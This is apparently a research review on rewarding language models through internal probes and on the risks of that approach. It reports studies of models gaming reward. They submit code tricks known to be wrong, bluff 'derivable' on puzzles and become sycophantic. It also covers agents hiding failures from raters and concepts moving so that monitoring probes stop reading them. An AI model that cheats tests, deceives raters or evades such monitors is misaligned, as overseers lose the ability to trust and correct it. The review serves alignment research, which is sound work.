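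Wu and Tang report that training hardly moved the shortcut direction, which kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original. They checked this only in runs without the penalty, so it's unknown whether the cheating that remained under the penalty still produced high shortcut scores. Their description of the score refers to the prompt's last token, but all rollouts for a prompt share that token's activations, which would make z zero for every rollout. Presumably they used activations from the rollout instead.

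### Penalizing the use of a concept

Code isn't the only setting for such penalties. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* includes a medical chat in which the reward partly favours sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried subtracting a probe's score from a reward:

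R − λ·S

The combined reward is R − λ·S, where R is the reward model's score, S is the score from a sycophancy probe on the reward model's own activations, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the experiment, a chatbot gave feedback on 300 poems after being told whether the user liked or disliked each one. Choosing the best of up to 32 responses by R alone made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion, while choosing by the combined reward made it depend less. No policy was trained against the combined reward, so the result shows only that the penalty works for selecting responses.

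Scoring individual answers is less useful when almost none of them looks sycophantic on its own. Fel and colleagues studied how preference training makes OLMo-3-7B more likely to give up its answer when a user objects. A language-model judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples. Filtering the data or adjusting rewards by a probe's score did no better than training more gently, probably because so few answers differed in score.

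What worked was a penalty on how much the model used the concept. Let v be the concept's direction, h the activations and s the output that matters, here the preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. The penalty is

((∇s·v)·(h·v))²

The factor ∇s·v measures how much s changes when the activations move along v, and h·v measures how strongly the concept is present. With this penalty, sycophancy stayed near its starting level while the model kept the benchmark gains from preference training. Versions with 13 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results. Although gradients passed through the activations, the original direction's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refit probe was still perfect.

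If ∇s·v is 0.5 and h·v is 4, the penalty is 4, and training can remove it by bringing either factor to zero. The model stops using the concept if ∇s·v becomes zero, and stops representing it if h·v does.

Fel and colleagues saw both in an image classifier trained to distinguish land birds from water birds. In the training images, every land bird appeared in front of land and every water bird in front of water. Ordinary training gave 51.6% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, and penalties on using the background raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. When the penalty contained only ∇s·v, the original probe still detected the background almost perfectly. When it also contained h·v and acted on the last layer, the network stopped representing the background. Blocking the gradient through h·v prevented this.

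### Where the concept goes

To explain why concepts move, Fel and colleagues analysed an extreme case in which developers delete a concept's direction during training. In their simplest model, an encoder W turns an input x into activations Wx, a projection P deletes the direction for an unwanted feature u, and the output is w·PWx. Once u is gone, the prediction error is −βu, where β measures how much u helps to predict the target. If u has variance 1, a gradient step with learning rate η changes the encoding of u by

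η·β·Pw

As long as u is useful, this is nonzero and points along Pw, the direction the output already depends on, so the concept starts to return at the first step. A probe for the deleted direction cannot detect it along Pw, but a refit probe can.

Developers could keep finding the new direction and deleting it. In a small nonlinear network, Fel and colleagues found that the result depended on how often they deleted it. With 20 or more steps between deletions, the concept returned in a form a linear probe could read. With 10 or fewer, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the variation in u, but a small neural network explained 99% of it. The model also kept using u, since its accuracy was 0.80 and the best possible was 0.806. They ran the experiment with one seed.

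The activations had come to represent u roughly as a product with another feature, c. If c is +1 and −1 equally often, u·c averages zero whatever the value of u, so a linear probe can't detect u. But a later layer that also has c can multiply u·c by c to recover u.

In this case, a refit linear probe would fail to detect the concept even though the model still relied on it. The language models trained against harmfulness probes showed little sign of this. Replacing the refit linear probe with a small neural network raised AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04, about the same as in a model trained without a harm penalty.

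## Checking that a readout still measures its concept

The first check, whether the readout measures its concept at all, should come before training. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features of good reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations for 1,000 solutions that had earned high rewards in reinforcement learning and 1,000 that had earned low ones. A small set of its features separated the two groups well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

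In the controls, however, all 16,384 features together scored only 0.005, so most of the apparent separation came from picking the features that happened to separate these solutions. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text had no such features. A classifier given only the words of the solutions reached an AUROC of 0.75 on held-out examples, and one given just three cues (the length, a properly closed reasoning section and a boxed final answer) reached 0.70. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the others. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflected whether a solution was complete. They didn't train a policy on these features, but such a policy could presumably have raised its reward by putting boxes around wrong answers.

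The robot features in *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tracked the task but did not help in choosing actions. The unmodified controller succeeded in all four test episodes. When a program instead sampled several short action sequences and carried out the one with the highest feature reward, the robot succeeded in one episode, the same as when the program chose at random or by random features. Four episodes are very few, but the test is worth copying because it requires no training. A readout that passes can still fail as a reward, as Yeung and Ramaswamy's arithmetic probe did despite being good at choosing answers.

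### What each test can show

After training, no single test distinguishes better behaviour, exploited errors and a changed representation, but several together usually can:

| Test | Behaviour improved | Outputs exploit the probe's errors | Representation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside measure of behaviour | Better | No better | No better |
| Original probe on new, labelled outputs | Still accurate | Scores bad outputs as good | Scores bad outputs as good |
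| Original probe on a fixed set of texts | Little change | Little change | Scores shift, or the ranking gets worse |
| Held-out probes on new outputs | Agree with the original | Catch some bad outputs, unless they share its errors | May fail too |
| Refit probe | Works | Works, if its examples include the new outputs | Works, unless this kind of probe can no longer read the concept |

Outside measures, such as a complete test suite or a web search, are the most direct way to check a readout, but they are also the hardest to get for the concepts that make internal rewards attractive. They are less independent if the same grader supplied the probe's labels, as Gemini did for Prasad and colleagues.

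The original probe needs testing on the policy's latest outputs, with new labels, because old texts can't show whether the policy has found new ways to exploit the probe's errors. Rescoring a fixed set of texts helps distinguish such exploitation from a changed representation. If the probe gives the same text a different score when applied to the policy's current activations, the model must have changed.

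Held-out probes help when their errors differ from those of the training probe. If the training probe's score improves much more than the held-out probes' scores on the same outputs, the policy has probably exploited errors specific to the training probe. But probes fitted to the same labels tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

A refit probe shows whether the information is still available, but not whether the old probe still works or the model uses the information. Fel and colleagues therefore order their tests by how much of the original probe each one changes. They start with the unchanged probe, then refit a linear probe, a nonlinear probe, and a probe at another layer, and finally use a separate model given only the input or output. In their bird classifier, they adjusted the activations at layer 9 so that land and water backgrounds had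 the same average. The original direction then detected the background with an AUROC of 0.44, and a refit linear probe reached 0.59. A nonlinear probe still exceeded 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. Testing only linear probes at layer 9 would have wrongly suggested that the concept was gone.

Steering, which Yeung and Ramaswamy tried, tests whether the policy uses the probe's direction. A failed test doesn't prove that the probe is inaccurate. Suppose one activation is the concept plus some noise, and a second is the same noise alone. The best linear probe subtracts the second activation from the first, so its direction is w = (1, −1). The concept affects only the first activation, but steering along w also changes the second, which later layers may use for something else.

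Fel and colleagues found such a gap between detecting a concept and controlling it. When they penalized their bird classifier for using the direction between its average activations on the two backgrounds, it reached about 90% accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. Penalizing a fitted probe's direction instead gave about 80%.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

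AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't change when all the scores shift by the same amount. Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1.5 for false claims and 1.5 for true ones, and the probe classifies any claim scoring above 0 as true. Its AUROC is 0.98, and it classifies about 7% of the false claims as true. If training adds 2 to every score, the AUROC is still 0.98, but the probe now classifies 69% of the false claims as true.

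Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar pattern in models whose reward contained no probe. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model logic puzzles, each with a list of facts and rules, and asked whether a stated goal followed from them. The model could answer "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that did follow. They deliberately gave "derivable" a fixed reward b even without a valid proof, while "underivable" received a reward r only if a checker accepted the list. If the checker accepts a share p of the model's lists, an honest answer to an underivable puzzle receives p·r on average. At the start p was 0.77, so with r equal to b, an honest answer received 23% less reward on average than a bluff.

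In ten models trained from this starting point, honest answers fell to at most 20% of the underivable puzzles. Before the training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a linear probe to the model's activations to predict whether a puzzle's goal was derivable. In all ten models, the unchanged probe still separated derivable from underivable puzzles well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But its scores for underivable puzzles had risen, and at its old cutoff it classified 55–98% of them as derivable.

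The collapsed models evidently still represented the right answer. The shift may have occurred because the probe measures partly what is true and partly what the model is about to answer. In the runs that ended honest, including some that had become dishonest and then recovered, the old cutoff still classified 91–99.6% of puzzles correctly. So the cutoff failed when the model was dishonest, which is when a developer would need it. The evidence comes from one small model, one synthetic task and activations at a single token.

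A threshold is only one number, so resetting it takes far fewer labels than fitting a new probe. In the bell-curve example, moving the threshold from 0 to 2 restores the original error rate. The labels have to come from the current model. A developer who checks only AUROC won't know that the threshold needs resetting.

Training through a fixed probe can cause a similar shift. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the probe's average scores for harmful and harmless answers both fell until it flagged no harmful answers, although the two groups remained separable. A new threshold might not have been enough to repair the probe, because its AUROC also dropped in Fel and colleagues' rerun.

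### Rotation and transfer

A concept can remain easy to detect even after its direction has rotated substantially. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that another developer had trained by reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Nabi ran both models on 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions. At each layer, the direction was the average activation for the problems minus the average for the questions. The cosine between the two models' directions averaged 0.45 (about 63°) across 28 layers, but a refit probe still had an AUROC of 1.00.

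Nabi never applied an old probe to the new model, so this doesn't show that one would have failed. The perfect AUROC is also weak evidence about how the model represents reasoning, since a classifier that used only word counts reached 0.99. Even within the starting model, the difference in averages and a fitted probe's direction had an average cosine of only 0.85. Some of the apparent rotation may therefore arise because many directions can separate two such distinct groups.

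*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) applied probes fitted on four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to those models' successors. The probes detected harmful requests and were fitted using pairs such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?". Each base model had two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (fine-tuned on its outputs). The direction separating harmful from safe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the unchanged probes' AUROC shifted by only −0.011 to +0.027.

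Geometry explains part of this. After a rotation by an angle θ, a fraction cos θ of the difference remains along the old direction, so a 30° rotation removes only 13%. For the distilled models, Tsatsos calculated that the old probes would keep 82–86% of the separation between harmful and safe requests if rotation were the only effect, but they kept 88–98%.

The probes that transferred to another model were partly detecting alarming language, so successful transfer doesn't guarantee that a probe measures its concept. On the paired requests, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that saw only the text. On an independent set, the advantage was as small as 0.03, and the probes flagged 29–42% of requests that sounded harmful but weren't.

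These results also provide little evidence about reinforcement learning. Tsatsos compared models trained with it to their base models and found nearly identical activations, with a cosine of at least 0.9998, so this comparison could not test whether a probe still works after a substantial change in activations. In Nabi's pair of models, by contrast, the same text produced last-layer activations with an average cosine of 0.49. Developers evidently can't tell from the name of a training method how much it will change the representation.

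*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fitted to a model partway through training fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further steps. Reversing the rotation of the model's activations corrected only about half of the drift, and the rest required a linear correction that also changed lengths and angles. The paper also describes a training objective that made activations resemble what a probe could reconstruct from them. Even new probes trained afterward were less accurate, which suggests that the activations no longer contained the information.

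### How a model's view of the same solution changes

A score on a fixed text can change even if the probe remains accurate, because the model's assessment of the text may have changed. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied this by training language models on programming problems with a flawed test suite. For example, a program could pass the tests by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 0.86, while its pass rate on a complete test suite peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12.

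Beigi and colleagues assembled a fixed set of problems and solutions, including honest solutions, cheats and ordinary failures. At every saved checkpoint, they asked the model whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what weakness in the tests it might exploit. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. To track the same three judgments inside the network, they computed a direction for each at a single checkpoint, then measured activations along those same directions at all the other checkpoints.

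The model improved first at judging whether a solution was correct, then at predicting whether it would pass the tests, and then at reasoning about exploits. All three abilities appeared before cheating became frequent. In one example, the model submits the "equal to anything" trick at step 40 and judges it correct. At step 80 it is unsure. By step 140 it writes that the trick doesn't solve the problem, but submits it anyway because the tests will accept it.

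A perfect probe for "the model believes this solution is wrong" would score the trick low at step 40 and high at step 140, so a penalty based on it would not have punished the cheating at first. The label for whether the code works is fixed, but the label for what the model believes can change during training. Beigi and colleagues therefore asked the model again at each checkpoint, although its answers are only indirect evidence of what it represents.

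To test whether the model used these directions, they also removed all three from its activations. This reduced cheating and largely preserved the model's ability to write code.

### Keeping interpretability as a test set

Mowshowitz's rule against the Most Forbidden Technique, which is using interpretability tools to train a model, would reserve those tools for testing the finished model.

In the comments on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, one critic argued that developers who train only on a model's behaviour can still examine its written reasoning, and then the internal activity that produced both. If they train on the internal activity and the bad behaviour disappears, the activity may have taken a form that their tools no longer detect, and they would have no earlier cause to examine. The critic therefore thought that having a detector outside the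 training process mattered more than any general rule about which signals to optimize.

One of Nanda's two main replies was that interpretability may not yet be a test set worth protecting. In February 2026 he wrote that he didn't trust any existing lie detectors, and he considered Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published safety reports experimental. If a tool can't detect a dangerous model, losing it does little harm. He thought evidence of damage to written reasoning made a stronger case for restraint, because people can already read and use that reasoning.

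He also replied that developers can hold some tools back from training. If training breaks linear probes, nonlinear probes may still work, as may activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A probe for one concept may also keep working after the model is trained on another concept.

The evidence so far only partly supports this. When Fel and colleagues sent gradients through a probe at layer 19, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, so a probe held back at a nearby layer would have failed too. But new linear probes worked throughout the network. It may therefore be more important for a developer to keep a good set of labelled examples out of training than to keep out any particular probe.

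Fel and colleagues point out that developers put indirect pressure on a model whenever they adjust its rewards or settings in response to misbehaviour they find. So a team that repeats a run until its held-out probe detects no problem has, in effect, trained on that probe. To avoid this, the team would have to use the probe rarely or keep another for the final decision.

### The dispute over refitting

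Nanda worries more about probes that developers refit regularly during training than about fixed ones. If a model learns to evade a fixed probe, a new probe can probably find the concept afterwards. If developers refit the probe every 100 steps, the model may eventually represent the concept in a way that no such probe can read. Nanda admits that refitting would probably also make the training more effective, as it did in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*.

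One commenter doubted that refitting adds a new kind of risk. The commenter argued that if a refit probe still finds the concept after it has moved, the model will probably keep changing in the same harmless way, so refitting and continuing would be no riskier than starting was. Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts much more optimization pressure on "the property of being probeable".

The commenter could be right about each refit while Nanda is right about the whole run. If the concept has an independent 2% chance of becoming unreadable at each refit, it has a 64% chance of becoming unreadable within 50 refits. The total risk is much smaller if a model becomes more likely to stay readable the longer it has been readable. Neither had measurements showing which is closer to the truth.

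Experiments published since then mostly support the commenter. After the constant refitting in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, new linear probes still detected harmfulness in the trained models with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the two starting models. On data not used in training or evaluation, AUROC changed by at most 0.02. Discarding the old probe and fitting a new one from scratch each time gave AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 at the best layer, although the concept became harder to read at some later layers.

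Fel and colleagues' results from a small nonlinear network support Nanda's concern, since frequent refitting pushed a concept into a form that linear probes could not read. That form developed more slowly than an ordinary change of direction, so it might not appear in a short fine-tuning run. Fel and colleagues say it is still unknown whether concepts stay readable in training runs as long as those of the largest models.

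## Internal readouts when human raters are systematically wrong

A reward based on the model's own knowledge would be most useful for work that people can't judge reliably. But people must supply the labels that locate this knowledge, and every check on the readout also needs trustworthy labels, which are hardest to get for such work.

### Errors that more ratings cannot remove

Taking the majority vote of more raters reduces random errors but makes systematic errors more likely. If each rater independently misjudges 10% of statements at random, a majority of three is wrong about 2.8% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.9%. But if a falsehood is so persuasive that each rater has a 90% chance of accepting it, a majority of three accepts it 97.2% of the time, and a majority of five 99.1%.

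Checking labels for contradictions doesn't reliably reveal systematic errors either. For example, when Wen and colleagues used a task of guessing which blog post a man wrote, the human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate.

People may also be worse at checking AI than earlier experiments suggested. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed work in which simple methods seemed to help people check a model's answers. The people probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes many tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

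### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters who reason well can still be wrong because they can't see everything a model did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the rater who reads its log.

Suppose a failed installation is worth −2 if the log shows the error and −4 if the agent hides it, since a hidden problem is harder to fix. Not attempting the installation is worth 0. A rater who finds nothing in the log about the package thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried. The rater therefore values this log at 0.25 × (−4) = −1, above the −2 for a log that shows the error. Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide its failures, unless the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is at least 50%.

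Lang and colleagues consider cases where the same events always produce the same log. They prove that if the policy that looks best to raters is not truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the one that looks best has at least one of two faults compared with the truly best one. The first, deceptive inflation, is making raters overestimate it more. The second, overjustification, is giving up real value so that raters underestimate it less, as when an agent prints a long log that nobody wants to prove that it did the work.

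Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see. In four small simulations, Lang and colleagues gave the learning program an exact model of the rater's beliefs, and it found the best policy in three, though one of those was by luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had turned off error messages, so developers can learn only an average value for the two outcomes, however many ratings they collect. Lang and colleagues suggest that letting raters ask the model what had happened would help.

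### Ninety checkable statements and ten persuasive falsehoods

A truth probe could test whether the model represents a statement as true, but fitting the probe runs into the same problem. Suppose developers have 100 statements. Raters can check 90 of them, half true and half false, and label them all correctly. The other 10 are persuasive falsehoods that raters would call true. The developers want the probe to detect whether a statement is true, but a language model may also represent whether raters would call it true, because it has learned from text in which people state their beliefs.

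Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let b be +1 if raters would call it true and −1 if they wouldn't. If each has its own direction in the activations, a linear probe can compute

score = w₁·t + w₂·b

On the 90 checkable statements, t and b are always equal, so the score is (w₁ + w₂)·t and only the sum of the weights matters. Three probes with the same sum give:

| w₁ (truth) | w₂ (rater belief) | Probability that a persuasive falsehood is true | Average loss on the 90 | Average loss on all 100, using rater labels |
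|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.086 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The 90 labels don't distinguish these probes, and testing them on more checkable statements wouldn't either. Which probe training produces depends on how strongly the model represents truth and rater belief. If the two signals are equally strong, gradient descent from zero weights gives them equal weight, as in the middle row. If the rater-belief signal is twice as strong as the truth signal, the resulting probe does just as well on the 90 labels but gives a persuasive falsehood a 92% chance of being true.

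Adding rater labels for the other 10 makes the truth probe appear to make ten mistakes and the belief probe none. A million statements in the same proportions would give the same average losses. If the 10 are left out, the two probes have equal losses again, and adding a correct label for just one of them gives the truth probe the lower loss. If experts label some of the 10 and raters label the rest, the truth probe has a lower loss than the belief probe only when the experts label more than half.

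Both probes give the same answers on the 90 cases, so random errors there wouldn't favour either one. But when used as a reward, the belief probe scores a persuasive falsehood as highly as a truth. If persuasion is easier to learn than accuracy, a policy trained on that reward could learn to produce only persuasive falsehoods.

### Eliciting Latent Knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with a story about an AI that runs the machinery of a vault holding a diamond. The AI predicts what the camera would show after each possible plan, and people judge the predicted videos. Some plans protect the diamond, while others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the video looks the same. To predict that video correctly, the AI must somehow represent the tampering.

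Developers therefore add a reporter, which uses the AI's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. A probe is a simple reporter. Developers train the reporter on plans that people can follow completely, and hope it will also answer correctly about plans that people can't follow.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would pass this training. The "direct translator" converts what the AI knows into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan. Both give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, but if people make a mistake, the human simulator does better in training because it copies the mistake. Choosing plans by the simulator's answers would again reward the AI for fooling people.

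Most of the report assumes perfect labels, because even training on perfect labels doesn't guarantee a direct translator. Preferring the simpler reporter might not help, since simulating a person could be simpler than translating the concepts of a very large model.

One proposal is to look for odd patterns in the reporter's answers. Suppose a plan includes a step that, unknown to people, makes tampering likely. The AI gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence a 1% chance, and treats them as independent. The camera then shows a diamond about half the time. People consider tampering and defence equally likely explanations, so the human simulator reports each in about 25% of cases. It reports both together in only 0.5%, though independent events with those frequencies would coincide in about 6%. The direct translator's answers don't have this strong negative correlation. Penalising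 such correlations would favour the direct translator without any labels for the hard cases, but Christiano and colleagues describe how a human simulator could learn to fake the expected pattern.

They are more optimistic about mistakes in the labels. Developers could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better. A second AI could point out how the person might be wrong, and people could leave doubtful cases unlabelled. Developers could also recheck the few labels that affect the reporter most. But the error rate must be very low. A reporter that needs 10,000 examples requires a rate well below 1 in 10,000, and one that needs a billion might tolerate almost no errors.

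In the example with 100 statements, these methods could remove the 10 wrong labels. That would restore the tie, but something else would still have to break it.

### Models trained to err on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether probes can find a correct answer that a model represents but doesn't give. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 tasks, for 96 models in all. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. On the addition task, for example, the mistake was to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high.

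Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured the share of the performance gap that each probe recovered:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Probes fitted to Bob's answers set the floor, at 0.53 on average, and probes fitted to correct answers in Alice's prompts set the ceiling, at 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when only the name changed and the questions were no harder.

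Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Probes fitted to Bob's wrong answers kept tracking his mistakes even in Alice's prompts, where the model answered correctly. The models evidently represented both the truth and the mistake, and the labels determined which one a probe tracked.

This makes the experiment easier than the problem with 100 statements. Alice's easy questions generally included some that Bob would get wrong, so the training labels distinguished the truth from his mistake. Training also required the models to keep answering correctly for Alice, which favored keeping a representation of the truth. Training only on mistaken ratings might not have that effect.

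Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untrustworthy answers from the model without correcting them. They recorded the usual pattern of probe scores across layers for Alice's easy questions and flagged prompts that departed from it. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, although the detector had seen no examples of Bob.

Probes fitted on easy questions don't always transfer well. In tests by Canavan and colleagues, some methods, including a probe fitted on number comparisons, sorted political statements by leaning instead of accuracy. Adding a label-free consistency loss didn't reliably solve such problems.

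A model may represent truth separately from what people believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fitted one probe to distinguish true statements from false ones, and another to distinguish falsehoods that people of a given era believed from those they didn't. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. This suggests that probes trained on suitable labels can separate truth from popular belief, though the paper warns that its truth probe may instead measure how coherent or likely a statement sounds.

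### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied the same problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by training a strong model on a weak model's labels. The weak model stood in for human raters and the strong one for a future AI that knows more than they do. The paper measures how much of the gap between the weak model's score and the score of the strong model trained on correct labels is recovered. If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the same strong model trained on correct labels scores 90%, half the gap has been recovered.

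On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap between their weak supervisors and the same student models trained on correct labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median recovery was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a loss that reinforced the student's confident predictions even when they contradicted the labels. But in predicting which ChatGPT answers people preferred, as a reward model does, students usually recovered only about 10%. EleutherAI later tried several methods on open models, and only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of helping consistently.

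These results depend on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. In one test, Burns and colleagues trained student probes on a model's activations for science questions. Some students learned from the labels of a weaker probe that used only part of the same activations, so they could copy its mistakes exactly. Others learned from equally accurate labels with random errors. The students trained on random errors were much more accurate than their labels, while those trained on copyable errors were barely more accurate than theirs.

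Burns and colleagues also made the supervisor's verdict trivial to copy by adding it to each prompt in a sentence such as "I think this is correct". Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2% without the confidence loss, and from about 80% to 4.6% with it. They expect future models to predict human judgments very well, so this setup could be closer to the real situation than their main experiments.

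Later theory supports this. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows, for linear regression, that a student can filter out its teacher's random variation but that the teacher's blind spots limit the student's performance. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its setting, training on biased labels does not converge on the right answer even with unlimited data. Training on a mix of two biased sources generally doesn't either. For this reason, *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) recommends choosing supervisors by what their students inherit from them, not by accuracy alone.

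### Choosing between ratings and a readout

Even a perfect readout of what a model believes would repeat the model's false beliefs. Most readouts also inherit mistakes from the labels used to fit them, whether those labels come from people or from another model. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that even correct labels can mislead. Developers can use a map to label "The city of Bissau is not in Congo" as true, whatever the model believes about Bissau. A probe fitted to such labels may reflect the developers' labelling choices instead of the model's knowledge.

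Suppose developers obtain a perfect readout of the model's beliefs about the 100 statements. The model is wrong about 6 of the 10 persuasive falsehoods and 8 of the 90 checkable statements, so the readout makes 14 errors, while the raters make 10. Using ratings for the 90 and the readout for the 10 would leave 6 errors, but developers would have to know which statements the raters can check.

If they don't know, they can ask experts to check the 12 statements on which the raters and the readout disagree. These are the 4 persuasive falsehoods that the model recognizes and the 8 checkable statements it gets wrong. This corrects every error except the 6 that both the raters and the readout make.

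The readout is useful here because many of its errors differ from the raters'. As Mallen and colleagues point out, it could therefore help even if it were no more accurate than the raters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly explains that a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70%, because each has information the other lacks. The student would have less to add if it had learned its mistakes from the same people who now rate it.

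| Situation | Better source of reward |
|---|---|
| Raters can check the outcome, and their errors are mostly random | Ratings |
| The goal is a preference the model can't infer, such as Wen and colleagues' liking for poems about the sun | Ratings |
| Raters can't see what happened, the model represents it, and some trusted labels separate truth from rater belief | A readout |
| The model has learned the same misconception that raters hold | Neither, without an outside measurement |

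The condition in the third row is demanding, but meeting it may not take many labels. Developers could plant errors that raters tend to miss, or collect cases where raters were confident and later events proved them wrong. They should keep some of these cases out of the fitting set to test whether the probe follows the truth or the raters' judgments. They would also need new cases as the policy changes.

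A readout can also help without supplying the reward. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains small networks on a model's activations to decide which of a weak supervisor's labels to trust, and the student learns only from those. In the example with 100 statements, a filter that removed the 10 wrong labels would prevent the student from learning them, even if it couldn't supply the right ones. But developers would have to fit the filter on cases where they know which labels are wrong, so it could miss the same persuasive falsehoods.

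Other researchers accept that some human judgments will be wrong and try to limit the effect of the errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. It proposes rules under which a side can win only with an argument that would survive errors in a small fraction ε of the human judgments. A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε for questions with no independent source of correct answers. Developers choosing between ratings and a readout have the same problem, because they can measure the error rates of both only on questions that someone can eventually settle.
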